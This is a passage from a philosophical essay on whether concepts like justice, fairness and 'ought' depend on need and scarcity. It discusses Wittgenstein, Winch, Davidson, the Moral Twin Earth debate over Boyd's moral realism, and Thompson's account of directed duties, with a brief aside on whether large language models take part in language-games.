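The last possibility is the hardest to understand. Riegelnik discusses Barry Stroud's reading, on which Wittgenstein was avoiding two opposite mistakes. One was the logician Gottlob Frege's view that the wood-sellers must be insane. The other was the view that people could count and calculate in ways quite different from ours. In his 1965 article, Stroud argued that the wood-sellers seem comprehensible only until we try to fill in the rest of their lives. Would they think that a plank standing on its edge became more wood when it fell flat? A man might carry as much wood as he could lift, drop it, and find that he had been carrying more than he could lift. A builder could not tell from the amount of wood he had bought whether he had enough for a house.

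Whether this is still selling depends on how the price relates to the rest of what these people do. Suppose each family burns a tenth of a cubic metre of wood a night. Two cubic metres will last twenty nights, however the seller stacked them. If a family that paid 40 coins complains that its wood ran out as soon as that of neighbours who paid 20, it already understands what is wrong with the price. But if nobody ever connects the price with warmth, building or any other use of wood, we have little reason to call the coins a payment.

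Need provides one such connection here, but other things could too. Sculptors who never felt the cold and wanted the logs only for carving could make the same complaint as the family. The example therefore suggests that selling requires buyers who care about what they get, whether or not they need it.

### Fair shares

We can apply the same test to "fair share". Imagine villagers who keep water in open tanks and say that two families have fair shares whenever their tanks cover the same area. One family's shallow tank holds one bucket, while another's deep tank holds nine. If the first family falls ill and protests that it has received less than its due, the villagers seem to have a concept like ours and a bad way of measuring. If nobody protests, and nobody can explain why equal areas matter, "fair share" is probably the wrong translation of their term.

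In *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin discusses a similar difference between what people call just and what they mean by calling it just. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that justice is the interest of the stronger, while Socrates holds that it concerns each person having and doing what is appropriate to him. Pitkin thinks they are answering different questions: Thrasymachus describes the arrangements that people in fact call just, while Socrates explains what people claim about an arrangement when they call it just. Both could be right, because a court might call a ruling just whenever it suited the rich, and thereby claim that the loser had got what he was due.

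Pitkin holds that someone who calls an arrangement just must be ready to explain what makes it just, and that not every answer counts as an explanation. People who would give the old no more than anyone else can still recognize "The old people raised us, so they get more" as an explanation. "Their tank covers the same area" is not one unless someone can say why area matters. Societies can therefore have very different standards of justice and still mean much the same thing by the word, although the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, discussed later, raises the question of how different their standards can be before they mean different things and no longer disagree.

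On this view, using "fair share" requires that shares matter to the people who get them and that these people can argue about who is due what. This condition concerns what beings care about, as does Hart's claim that the vocabulary of harm presupposes a wish to live. It does not require that they need what is shared, and beings can quarrel over something they want but do not need, as Athena and Poseidon did over Athens.

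Even beings who wanted nothing they could divide might understand other kinds of fairness. Wittgenstein argued that games need not all share any one feature. Some involve winning and others skill or luck, and the similarities overlap as they do between members of a family. "Fair" may work the same way. A fair share, a fair mark and a fair trial resemble one another, but only the first has to involve dividing something up. So even if the sixth step were true of "fair share", it might be false of "fair trial".

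People who cannot take part in these arguments, such as the villager's baby, can still be victims of injustice. In *Wittgenstein vs. Rawls*, Read warns that Cavell's phrase "the conversation of justice" could lead us to limit justice to those who can converse. This would exclude animals, very young children, very ill people and everyone not yet born. Read sees this as a reason to doubt that justice is the first virtue of social institutions.

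### Birth, death and sexual relations

In §206, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language she does not know, and asks when she could say that the people there give or obey orders. He answers that the common behaviour of mankind is our "system of reference" for interpreting an unknown language. For example, if one person makes a sound, and another sighs and fetches a bucket, the sound may have been an order.

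The British philosopher Peter Winch developed this idea in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). He discussed the Azande of central Africa, who gave poison to chickens and took the birds' survival or death as an answer to their questions. Winch argued that we misunderstand such practices if we treat them as bad science. But he also thought that human life limits how differently people can live. Every society has to deal with birth, death and sexual relations. Customs around them vary greatly, but they matter so much everywhere that an outsider can look to them for the point of a puzzling practice.

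Suppose the explorer sees a dead man's land and tools go to his sister's sons. His own sons get nothing and do not object, though the explorer thinks they have been robbed. She then learns that these people trace descent through mothers and that the sons will inherit from their mother's brother, so she can see what they think they are due. She could work this out because these people, like her own, have children and die, leaving things that others can use.

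Winch's three fixed points would give the explorer less help in understanding beings who were never born and never died, though perhaps still some. Scarcity is not one of the three, so his account does not suggest that we would find it hard to understand people who lived in plenty.

In an earlier essay, "Nature and Convention" (1960), Winch had argued that any society with a language must treat truthfulness as a virtue. If people said "It's raining" as often on dry days as on wet ones, no child could learn what the sentence meant. His argument depends on what it takes to have a language, so it would also apply to talking creatures that needed nothing. If it succeeds, such creatures would have at least one standard for criticising liars, for a reason unconnected with scarcity.

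### A language nobody could interpret

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that there could be a language we could never interpret. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he considered the idea that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that it was not speech. If we could not connect a creature's noises with anything it did or noticed, we would have no reason to call them a language.

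Wittgenstein makes a similar point in §207, where he imagines people whose behaviour seems intelligible but whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions. If we gag one of these people, his actions fall into confusion, but Wittgenstein says there is still not enough regularity for us to call it language. In §243, by contrast, he imagines people who speak only to themselves, and thinks an explorer could learn to translate them by listening to their resolutions and watching what they did next. These people never use words to bargain or ask for help, and their speech is intelligible because it is connected with their actions, not because they depend on one another.

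Davidson also argued that an interpreter has to work out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time, and can do this only by assuming that they are right about most things. In his example, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. We might conclude that the friend has misjudged the mast's position, or that he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can consider either possibility only because we agree with him about boats, masts and nearly everything else.

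The same reasoning creates a problem for Wittgenstein's example of the lion. We would have no good reason to think the lion was talking unless we understood some of what it said, and if we understood most of it, we could use that to work out the rest, as we did with the lioness's word for how the lions ate.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that a language could be beyond our ability to understand. He imagined people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They could not follow our physics, but they would be wrong to conclude that physicists were not saying anything. Davidson could reply that these people would understand a physicist who asked for bread, so they would have plenty of evidence that she could speak. That reply defends Davidson's claim about total failure but leaves partial failure possible. A defender of the sixth step needs only partial failure.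 He can allow that beings without needs would talk to us easily about stones and stars, and still say that they could never grasp what we meant by "fair".

However, Nagel's people fail because they cannot follow an explanation, which is different from lacking a need. The god at the well could follow our explanations of thirst as easily as those of the stars, and could test its understanding by predicting which households would complain.

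Large language models, which generate text by modelling patterns in human writing, are almost the reverse of the lion, because they are never thirsty but people readily understand their sentences. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein disagree about whether these models take part in our language-games. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, argues that they function as language users in Wittgenstein's sense, since they can take a human's place in online language-games, but are not "full-blown" language users. Mollema thinks that meaningful language use requires a system that maintains itself, as living bodies do. This view comes close to making need a condition of meaning. But Mollema also quotes Martin Stokhof's suggestion that our relation to such systems is a matter of attitude, and that people who grew up with them as they do with humans would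 have the same attitudes to both.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes a stricter view, on which the programs reproduce regularities in our speech and only humans decide what is correct and answer for it. If a program generates "I promise to remind you at six" and no reminder comes, the user can blame the company that runs it, but on this view the program has not broken a promise, because it never made one. Fenoglio thinks better performance could not change this, since making a commitment requires a position among others who can challenge and penalise one another. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. On this account the programs lack accountability rather than need, but the two may be connected, since it is hard to see how anyone could penalise something to which nothing mattered.

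### Playing at trains

In §282, Wittgenstein describes a case between sharing a practice fully and not sharing it at all. When our children play at trains, their game is connected with what they know about trains. Children in a tribe that had never seen a train could learn the game from others and play it without knowing it was copied from anything. He suggests we might say the game did not make the same sense to them as to us.

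Beings without needs who had picked up the words "fair share" from us might be like these children. They could divide pebbles into equal piles and say "That's not fair" when one pile was smaller, without knowing why anyone would mind. The meaning claim is plausible for them, because they would not know how to answer if we asked whether a sick child should get a bigger pile.

But the tribe's children could learn why a passenger in the game runs along the platform if someone told them about people who live far from their work and have to get home at night. They would not have to catch a train themselves, just as the god did not have to be thirsty.

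## Moral Twin Earth: the same words in another society

The talking lioness's word for the order in which lions ate was hard to translate because she used it so differently from any word of ours. Suppose instead that travellers from Earth reach a planet where translation seems easy, because the people speak what sounds like English. They argue about what is "right", feel guilty about doing "wrong" and teach their children to be "just", but their verdicts differ from ours. They might disagree with us about what is right, or they might be talking about something else, like an American and an Englishman who argue about the best "football" player without noticing that they have different games in mind.

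If people's needs help determine what their moral words refer to, beings with different needs could use the same words without ever contradicting us.

### Water on Twin Earth

Philosophers compare such planets with one that Hilary Putnam imagined in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different, long chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water". Putnam thought that our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, and that this was already true in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry and speakers on both would have described "water" the same way. So what a word like "water" refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. If a visitor from Earth points at a lake and says "That isn't water," and a local says "Yes, it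 is," both are right, because they are using the word for different liquids.

### Boyd's account of moral words

Richard Boyd applied a similar idea to morality in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). He wanted to show that goodness could be a natural property, the kind science can investigate. G. E. Moore had argued that it could not, because for any natural property, such as being pleasant, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Boyd's theory explains how this question can make sense even if goodness is that property, just as people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists discovered that it is.

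On this theory, "good" refers to the property that causally regulates our use of the word (Freiman 2014, *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*). A property regulates a word if, over time, it tends to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For example, people test liquids, correct one another's mistakes and defer to chemists, so their beliefs about "water" gradually come to fit H₂O. Similarly, people try out ways of living, see what goes wrong and change their minds about what is "good". If one natural property has been regulating these changes, "good" refers to it, even if nobody can yet say what it is.

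Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs and tend to support one another. David Brink held a related view. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) quotes his suggestion that moral properties are those that bear on the "maintenance and flourishing of human organisms", which includes meeting their needs.

These views lead to an unusual version of the meaning claim. Human need would help to determine what "good" refers to, much as the chemistry of our lakes determines what "water" refers to. A speaker who felt none of those needs, such as a god, could learn the word from us and refer to the same property, just as someone who has never been thirsty can talk about H₂O. But if a separate community had different needs and its own word "good", that word would probably refer to something else.

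### The twins and the missionary

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against Boyd with a case they first published in 1991. They suppose that his theory is correct about us and that the property regulating our use of "right" is consequentialist, meaning it depends on how much good an action does overall. They then imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. Its inhabitants, the twins, also use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions and institutions, usually act on these judgements and treat them as especially important. But the property regulating their use of these words is deontological, meaning it depends on duties that can hold even when breaking them would do more good. Horgan and Timmons suggest that the difference comes from temperament, because the twins feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less strongly than we do.

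Suppose the authorities in a town can prevent a riot that would kill ten people by framing an innocent man. After long reflection, people on Earth say that this would be right, and the twins say that it would not. The argument against Boyd then runs as follows:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" refers to the property that regulates its use among the people speaking.
2. Different properties regulate its use on the two planets.
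3. So if his theory is true, the word refers to one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth.
4. In that case, we do not contradict the twins when we say "Framing him is right" and they say "Framing him is not right". Both statements could be true.
5. But we and the twins really would disagree.
6. So Boyd's theory is false.

The fifth step rests on intuition, but Freiman gives some support for it. A visitor to Putnam's Twin Earth who insists that "water" is H₂O will withdraw her objection once she learns that the locals use the word for XYZ. But a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who learns what regulates the twins' use of "right" will still think that the authorities should frame the man and that the twins are mistaken.

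R. M. Hare had described a similar situation in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns from his grammar book which of their words corresponds to "good". He applies it to meek, gentle people, while the cannibals apply it to bold people who collect many scalps. If the word only described people, he would be talking about meekness and they about scalp-collecting, so both could be right. Hare thought they obviously disagree, because both use the word to commend people. As Merli (2002) explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Hare concluded that the primary meaning of "good" is evaluative, not descriptive.

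Horgan and Timmons call Boyd's theory "chauvinistic" because it builds human standards into the meaning of moral words. They compare it with the theory that a belief is a particular physical state of the human brain. That theory implies that Martians made of silicon have no beliefs, however sensibly they talk and act.

Horgan and Timmons think the same problem arises on Earth. Putnam described an argument about government spending on welfare with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick. The colleague thought all such spending was morally wrong. Both men had thought carefully about the question, and more information would probably not have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", Boyd's theory seems to imply that they were not really disagreeing. Boyd can reply that a word's reference depends on the practice of a whole community, not on each speaker's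 opinions. Two doctors with rival theories of gout can both be talking about gout because they learned the word from the same profession. This is a good reply for Putnam and Nozick, but it does not help with the twins, who have never had contact with us.

### Whether our intuitions are evidence

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants for the sake of argument that we have the intuition of disagreement, but denies that it is evidence of what "right" means. Putnam asks English speakers to apply their own word to an unfamiliar liquid, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in another language that happens to sound like one of theirs means the same thing, which speaking English does not qualify them to answer. A woman who can talk about elms with her neighbours may not know what would make a word in an imaginary language a word for elms.

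Dowell also appeals to how children learn to speak. A blind child who knows water only from bathtubs and cups, by its taste and feel, can use the word competently, though a different liquid with the same taste and feel would fool her. Children learn moral words early too, and it would be surprising if learning "wrong" gave them "the skills of a field linguist". Dowell prefers a theory, adapted from Ruth Millikan, on which a word's meaning depends on what has made it useful enough for people to keep using it. Competent speakers need not know what that is, so they may feel strongly that they disagree with the twins and be mistaken.

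This is a serious objection to relying on judgements about foreign words. Sinhababu responds in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* with two cases without a second language or speaker. In the first, you wake up in an alien hospital after a spaceship crash that may have damaged your moral judgement. The nurse asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and you say it would be wrong. She then tells you that you come from a planet where total happiness regulates the word "right". If Boyd's theory is true, you should conclude that pushing the man is right. Most people would probably not think the nurse had settled the question. But if she had told you that XYZ regulated the word "water" on your planet, you would accept that water was XYZ.

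In the second case, politicians in your society win elections by proudly expressing racist and sexist values, and you start to worry that, over the whole of history, racism, sexism and deference to the rich might turn out to be the strongest influences on people's use of "right". Sinhababu says that Boyd's theory would then make racism right, and that he would not start believing that racism is right even if the worry proved correct. Boyd could answer that an influence regulates a word, in his sense, only if it works by making people's beliefs more accurate, and prejudice usually makes them less accurate. But if this means accurate about what is really right, the theory has assumed what it was supposed to explain. The case of the nurse is harder for Boyd, because her story already includes thousands of years of careful debate.

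David Merli has a different reason for discounting the intuition. He defends the view that what our moral words refer to depends on the theory we would accept after the best possible reflection. By then, people on Earth would have considered something like the twins' theory and rejected it. Merli thinks they would also deny that the twins meant the same as us by "right", and that we should trust their judgement because they would know more than we do. We feel that we disagree with the twins partly because each theory currently seems to contain some truth. But people can reject a theory completely and still think it is about the same subject. Astronomers reject the theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, for example, but still think it was about the planets.

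Some critics accept that we and the twins would not disagree. They say that readers who think otherwise have overlooked details of the story, or that their intuition only reflects the limits of their knowledge. Rubin (2014) argues in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* that the case against Boyd still holds despite these replies. Jorn Sonderholm also tried to explain the intuition away. Horgan and Timmons (2015) reply in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* that the best overall explanation of our intuitions gives us reason to trust them.

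### Disagreement without a shared meaning

A defender of Boyd can instead accept that we disagree with the twins but deny that this requires our words to refer to the same property. Geirsson (2014) points out in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* that people can use a word to refer to something it does not strictly stand for. If I ask about "the man drinking a martini" and his glass contains only water, you may still know whom I mean, and we can disagree about him. Similarly, visitors to Putnam's Twin Earth might spend months arguing with the locals about how to control access to groundwater. Even if they later learned that "water" referred to different liquids in their two languages, their disagreement would still have been genuine, because both sides were using the word for the liquid under their feet.

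This shows that people can disagree even when their words differ in reference, but it is less clear how it helps with the twins. Both sides can talk about the groundwater and differ over how to manage it, whereas we and the twins can both talk about framing the innocent man but differ over whether to call it "right". If the visitors began using "right" for the property that the twins' word refers to, they would have to agree that framing him was not right, and their disagreement would vanish. Geirsson also notes that two words can share much of their meaning but refer to different things, as the two words for water share the idea of a clear, tasteless liquid. That is more promising, but it doesn't settle which shared part of the meaning of "right" we and the twins disagree about.

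In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) reply that whether two people disagree depends on their attitudes, not on whether their sentences contradict each other. Suppose someone from another world says that it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, and we then learn that his word "conscious" means "able to speak". We misunderstood him, but we still disagree with him, because he thinks it is fine to torture some beings that are conscious.

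They apply this to a pair of speakers like us and the twins. Sonya, from Earth, says that giving to charity is "obligatory", and Kano, from another planet, says it isn't. Even if "obligatory" refers to a different property on each planet and both statements are true, Sonya and Kano probably still disagree about charity. Sonya probably believes that people have weighty reasons to give and usually ought to, all things considered, and Kano probably denies both. This is a good explanation of the intuition, but it assumes that Sonya and Kano share the concepts of a reason and of what one ought to do all things considered. If those words also referred to different things on each planet, we could raise the same problem about them.

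Surveys of people without training in philosophy give some support to the idea that two people can disagree without contradicting each other. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe report in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* that, in some moral conflicts, people tend to say that two speakers disagree but that neither has to be saying anything incorrect. In an earlier experiment, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) asked people to imagine two individuals with opposite opinions about an act such as stabbing a stranger to test a knife. Participants usually said that at least one must be wrong if both came from the participants' own culture. They were much less likely to say this if one was an extraterrestrial who cared nothing for love or friendship and wanted only to increase the number of pentagons in the universe.

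Such findings weaken the fourth and fifth steps of the argument, because people may feel that we disagree with the twins without thinking that one side must be mistaken. But the findings do not confirm Boyd's account of what "right" means, because some participants may have doubted that moral questions have correct answers. Pölzler and Wright (2019) found in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that most people they surveyed denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues.

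### Good as a member of a kind

Christopher Freiman's own reply develops an idea from the philosopher Peter Geach. A big ant is big only for an ant, since it is tiny compared with almost any other animal. Geach thought that "good" always works this way, so we cannot know what makes something good until we know what kind of thing it is. Freiman adds the view, which Foot shared, that a good human being is one with the traits that a characteristic human life requires.

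If the twins are human beings like us, "good human being" refers to the same thing on both planets, and at least one side is wrong about what it takes to be one. Freiman compares this to a dispute between zoologists. If our zoologists say a good lion has sharp claws and the twins' zoologists say it has dull ones, they disagree about lions, regardless of what has influenced their use of the word "good".

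Freiman, however, imagines twins who are a different kind of being, having evolved to be more like worker ants that can reason. They care no more about their own children or lives than about anyone else's, and want only what benefits the group. He accepts that "good human being" would refer to something different on their planet (if we should call them human at all), but finds this no more problematic than the fact that good lions differ from good elephants.

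This view gives a clear answer when needs differ. The twins and we would each be right about our own kind, so nobody would have to disagree. That seems plausible for judgements about who is a good specimen, but not for decisions that affect both kinds. Suppose one of these twins is visiting Earth when a ferry sinks. She can reach either a human child or two strangers, and the child's father begs her to save his daughter. She says she ought to save the two, and he says she ought to save the child. They clearly disagree about what she should do, and telling them that a good twin is impartial but a good father isn't will not settle it.

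### Twins who have never known scarcity

Horgan and Timmons gave their twins the same surroundings as ours, so their case cannot show whether scarcity makes a difference. To test this, we can change the case so that the twins need food and water as much as we do but have always had more than enough of everything. They use "just" and "unjust" about trials, contests and the stories people tell about one another. They have never applied either word to how things are shared, because they have never had to share.

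Three of the twins and three people from Earth are in a spaceship when it breaks down. They have sixty litres of water and must wait ten days for rescue, so each can have a litre a day. The captain wants to take half the water for himself, which would leave the other five with 0.6 litres a day each and make them ill. The people from Earth say this would be unjust. The table shows three answers a twin might give.

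| The twin's answer | Do we disagree about what ought to happen? | Do we disagree about what is just? |
|---|---|---|
| "He ought not to take it, because the rest of us will fall ill. But only verdicts and stories can be unjust." | No | Probably not, since the twin's word is narrower |
| "He may take it. He flew the ship, so it is his due." | Yes | Yes |
| "He may take it. And only verdicts and stories can be unjust." | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason |

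The answers suggest that we should consider "ought" and "just" separately. To tell whether the twin agrees with us about what ought to happen, we need only know whether she would let the captain take the water and approve of his taking it. Her history of plenty makes no difference to that. Whether she agrees with us about what is *just* depends on what else she would call unjust and why. We should expect this difference if "ought" is a thin concept and "just" a thick one.

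The second answer matters most for the claim about meaning. This twin has never seen a shortage, but she can apply her word to one by asking what the captain is due, as she would ask what a singer is due in a contest. We may think she is wrong about the captain, but we can argue with her, perhaps by saying that he was paid to fly the ship or that nobody can earn the right to make five people ill. If twins could commonly reason this way, the concept of justice would not depend on a history of scarcity.

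Boyd's theory does not settle the question. If the property regulating our use of "just" is a good way of dividing scarce goods, the twins' word refers to something else. If it is giving people what they are due, the same property could regulate both words, and scarcity would only have given us more occasions to use ours. Our past use of the word may fit both descriptions equally well. Freiman's account gives a clearer answer because the twins share our nature. If justice is a virtue that a characteristic human life requires, they need it too, even if they have had less practice because they live in plenty.

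### What we use "ought" to do

The sinking ferry and the broken spaceship both suggest that we can disagree about what to do even when our other moral words differ. Merli uses a phrase suggested by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, "the last ought before action", for the thought that settles what to do once we have considered everything else, including morality, money, beauty and our own interests. I might call a trip "financially crazy" to persuade you to stay at home, or to persuade you to be reckless for once and come. What I want you to do depends on whether I also think money should decide the matter.

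Merli suggests that words such as "right" could refer to natural properties, as Boyd thought, while the final "ought" in deliberation expresses a commitment to acting. We and the twins could then disagree about what to do even if we used "right" to refer to different properties. Sinhababu objects that this does not help with the alien nurse, because she asks for a moral judgement. Her patient would have to say that pushing the man was morally right but that he was against it anyway, and he would seem to be giving up his moral belief too quickly.

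Ralph Wedgwood's "Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms" (2001) makes this connection with action the basis of meaning. On his view, the role a concept plays in deciding what to do makes it the concept it is. Roughly, someone who judges "I ought to do this", in the all-things-considered sense, is committed to planning to do it. A being that saw no connection between such judgements and its plans would not have our concept of "ought", whatever it applied the word to. Seeing the connection would be enough to have the concept, even for a being that had never needed anything. Aristotle's gods might lack it because they make no practical decisions, but a god that had to decide where to send the rain could have it.

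Wedgwood thinks that this role also determines what "ought" refers to. The word "and" works in a similar way. From "It is cold and wet", we can infer that it is cold and that it is wet, and from those two statements we can infer the first. Any word that supports the same inferences refers to the same thing as "and", because nothing else would make them all reliable. Similarly, "ought" refers to whatever makes it correct to move from judging that we ought to do something to planning to do it.

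In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks whether two communities could give a word exactly this role and still refer to different things. Suppose that we and the twins always plan to do what we judge we "ought" to do, but our word refers to doing the most good and theirs to doing one's duty. If we said that the authorities ought to frame the innocent man and the twins said that the authorities ought not to, both statements would be true. To ask whose "ought" the authorities ought to follow, we would have to use one of the two, and the answer might be whichever one we used.

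If Wedgwood is right, this could not happen. But his comparison with "and" works only if there is a standard for correct plans, as there is for reliable inferences, and that standard is the same for everyone. A Kantian will say there is such a standard, because every being that makes plans uses reason to make them. A follower of Foot may say that what counts as planning well depends on what a kind of being needs, in which case "ought" could refer to different things for us and for the rational worker ants. The dispute about whether morality depends on need would then affect even the thinnest moral concept, but it would be about what the concept refers to, not who could have it.

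The role of "just" is less simple. A mayor might think it unjust to take grain from the one farmer who saved some, and still decide she ought to because the town is starving. Taking it wouldn't show that she misunderstands the word "unjust". So two communities could give "just" the same weight in their decisions and apply it to quite different things, as they might with "polite". To find out whether they shared our concept, we would have to ask what they thought people were due, and what reasons they would accept in an argument about that.

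## Thompson's Martians: whether strangers to our kind can be wronged

Suppose some Martians landed who had our concept of justice, argued about what everyone was due and could follow our arguments about it. That would not settle whether we owed them anything. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), Thompson asks what has to connect two beings before one can wrong the other. His question concerns the scope claim, but the connections he considers are custom, kind and reason, not need or power. The Martians might be as needy and as dangerous as we are but share no ancestors, upbringing or history with us.

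### Doing wrong and wronging someone

Some acts are wrong but do not wrong anyone. If you pry into my private life and I lie to put you off, I may have reason to be ashamed, but Thompson thinks I have not wronged you. If I break a promise to drive you to hospital, I do wrong you. My duty to drive you was a directed duty, which is a duty owed to someone who has a complaint if I break it.

An undirected duty, O(*x*, *A*), connects a person with an act, meaning that *x* must do *A*. A directed duty, O(*x*, *y*, *A*), connects two people and an act, meaning that *x* owes it to *y* to do *A*. The law has a similar distinction. A verdict of "guilty" describes one person, who may have shot a rare bird or knocked down an old building. In a lawsuit for damages, one person claims that another has wronged her. Darwall and Darwall (2011), in *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability*, add that the person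 wronged has a special authority to complain, ask for an apology or forgive, and nobody else can decide this for her. Other people can only blame the wrongdoer, as members of the moral community.

Directed duties may also solve a problem raised by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Suppose a tyrant will murder five people unless you kill a woman called Sylvia. Most people think you should refuse. But if killing is what is wrong, it is odd that you may not kill one person to prevent five killings. Thompson suggests that there is a separate requirement for each person. If we put Sylvia in the place of *y*, we get everything that people owe to her, and this does not depend on the number of other victims. Killing her would break your duty to her, but refusing would not break your duty to the five, because the tyrant would be the one who killed them.

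Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty directed, or owed to someone in particular. For the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has a right when her well-being is a sufficient reason for another person to have a duty. On this view, the villagers who cancelled the festival they had promised a god would not have wronged him if nothing could make his life go worse. H. L. A. Hart held instead that we owe a duty to the person who can release us from it, and a god could do that. Thompson doubts that either account can explain directed duties without presupposing them. Releasing someone from a duty takes more than not minding what he does. At a traditional Jewish wedding, he says, the bride does not sign the marriage contract, but people watch her for signs of despair and call off the wedding if they see any. Whether the wedding goes ahead depends on her wishes, yet she has not given anyone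 her consent. Consent is already a relation between two particular people, so it cannot explain how such relations are possible.

### One relation with two ends

Many systems of rules create directed duties. Thompson imagines a simplified Roman Empire in which only Roman citizens can make a traditional Roman contract, and a more general law covers trade among Romans, Greeks and Jews. A slave has no rights under either law, but he can play chess with his master and complain if the master cheats. So two people can be equals under one set of rules without having any standing towards each other under another.

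Thompson's main argument is about what any such system requires. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a debtor thinks "I owe her this" and his creditor thinks "he owes me this", they are thinking of one relation from its two ends.
2. Such a relation can exist only among beings who are typically able to grasp it.
3. So the debtor and the creditor must be able to think of the same relation, under the same system of rules.
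4. It must not be an accident that their thoughts match.
5. Their thoughts match by more than accident only if they have a common source.
6. So beings can owe each other things only if their ideas of owing have a common source.

The second step makes owing different from a relation such as being taller, which holds between two mountains even if nobody notices it. Thompson compares this step to the principle that a ruler must publish his laws, and mentions a Greek tyrant who was said to have put his on top of a high pillar where nobody could read them. Both the one who owes a directed duty and the one to whom it is owed must normally be able to know about it. If a rule protects beings who would learn of it only by chance, they are like the rare birds, and someone who breaks the rule does wrong without wronging them.

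### The contract in the Alps

The fourth and fifth steps depend largely on a story about two peoples who have never heard of each other. The Lombards learn their traditional law of contract along with their language and religion, and a jury of Lombards settles any dispute. The Schlombards live across the Alps. By a freak accident, their law and language are the same as the Lombards' in every detail, so they also call themselves "Lombards".

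A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains, and each takes the other for one of his own people. They agree on terms and go through the song, dance and handshake that seal a contract in both countries. Each goes home believing that the contract binds them both.

Thompson says the Lombard and the Schlombard have made no contract. The Lombard thinks he has a claim under Lombard law, but the Schlombard has never been subject to that law. The Schlombard thinks he has a duty under his own law, but that law gives the Lombard no claim. They are "like ships passing in a juridical night". If both had lived under the general law of the empire and used its formalities, they would have been bound, because one law would have covered them both. Two laws are still separate even if their content is the same. Turkey adopted the Swiss civil code in 1926 with minor changes, but this did not make people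 in Turkey subject to Swiss law.

Thompson says the same about language. Captain Cook lands on an island where the people happen to speak a language exactly like English. He asks where he can get a shave, follows the directions and gets one. Thompson denies that this was a conversation. That is harder to accept than his verdict about the contract, because a contract depends on a particular legal institution, while conversation seems to require only that people understand each other. And if Cook went back to ask about supper, he and the islanders would begin to adjust to each other's answers, so the match between their words would soon be more than luck.

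In a second story, neighbouring households replace the two peoples, and God gives the head of each household a separate list of ten commandments. The lists differ, but each forbids killing any creature that can reason. Everyone is now safe from everyone else, and so is any passing Martian. But each household obeys its own law, and nothing about that law implies that the neighbours would normally know of it. A household might even have good reason to keep it secret. Thompson concludes that these people act on different principles with the same content, and that the commandments do not give them duties to one another. The Martian would be glad of the rule but could not claim its protection as something she was owed.

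These stories make a good case about law, but it is less clear that they tell us anything about morality. Suppose the Lombard handed over three sheep in return for salt in the spring, and the Schlombard then discovered the mistake and kept both the sheep and the salt. No jury could convict him of breaking a contract. But the Lombard could say, "You let me give you my sheep because I trusted you," without mentioning Lombard law. Thompson does not deny that people have such complaints. He asks what common source they could have and considers three answers.

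### Practice, kind and reason

| Common source | Associated with | Whom we could wrong at a first meeting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared practice | Hume | People brought up in the same practice | Human outsiders have no claim on us |
| A shared life form | Aristotle and Foot | All human beings | We must know our own kind in a special way, and Martians are left out |
| Shared reason | Kant | Every being that reasons about what to do | One law must be at work in all of them |

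If justice is a practice, as Hume thought, the matching thoughts of debtor and creditor have a common source, as those of two chess players do, because people learn a practice from one another. But then people outside the practice can rely only on our kindness, and Thompson thinks that kindness has the wrong structure. A kind person might kill Sylvia to save five others, or kill a few stubborn foreigners so that thousands of their compatriots could enjoy better institutions, but we think he would wrong the people he killed.

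A follower of Hume can say that this conviction is itself a product of our customs. Thompson answers that anyone who holds it has to reject Hume's theory, because it treats outsiders as people we can wrong. Customs may explain how we came to think this, but that does not show that justice applies only among those who share the customs.

For Aristotle and Foot, the common source is the human life form. Human beings normally develop a sense of what they owe one another, as they normally develop hands, though either development can go wrong. This covers everyone from the Lombards to the foreigners. Thompson uses a story, from memoirs attributed to the composer Dmitri Shostakovich, that Stalin had the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine shot. If the story is true, Stalin wronged every one of them, whatever Soviet law allowed. On this view, that judgement is implicitly about human nature, but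 nobody reaches it by studying human beings as a doctor studies the liver. Someone can develop normally and know nothing about livers, but failing to see the injustice of the shootings is a sign that development has gone wrong. So a follower of Aristotle has to explain how we can know part of our own nature without investigating it.

Martians have a different life form, so on this view we could not wrong them at a first meeting. Thompson says other virtues might protect them. He admits that Hume could have said the same about human outsiders, but he thinks the two cases differ. We have learned from the history of the twentieth century that it is wrong to kill people for grand purposes, but we have only intuitions about Martians, drawn from stories that are hard to think about clearly.

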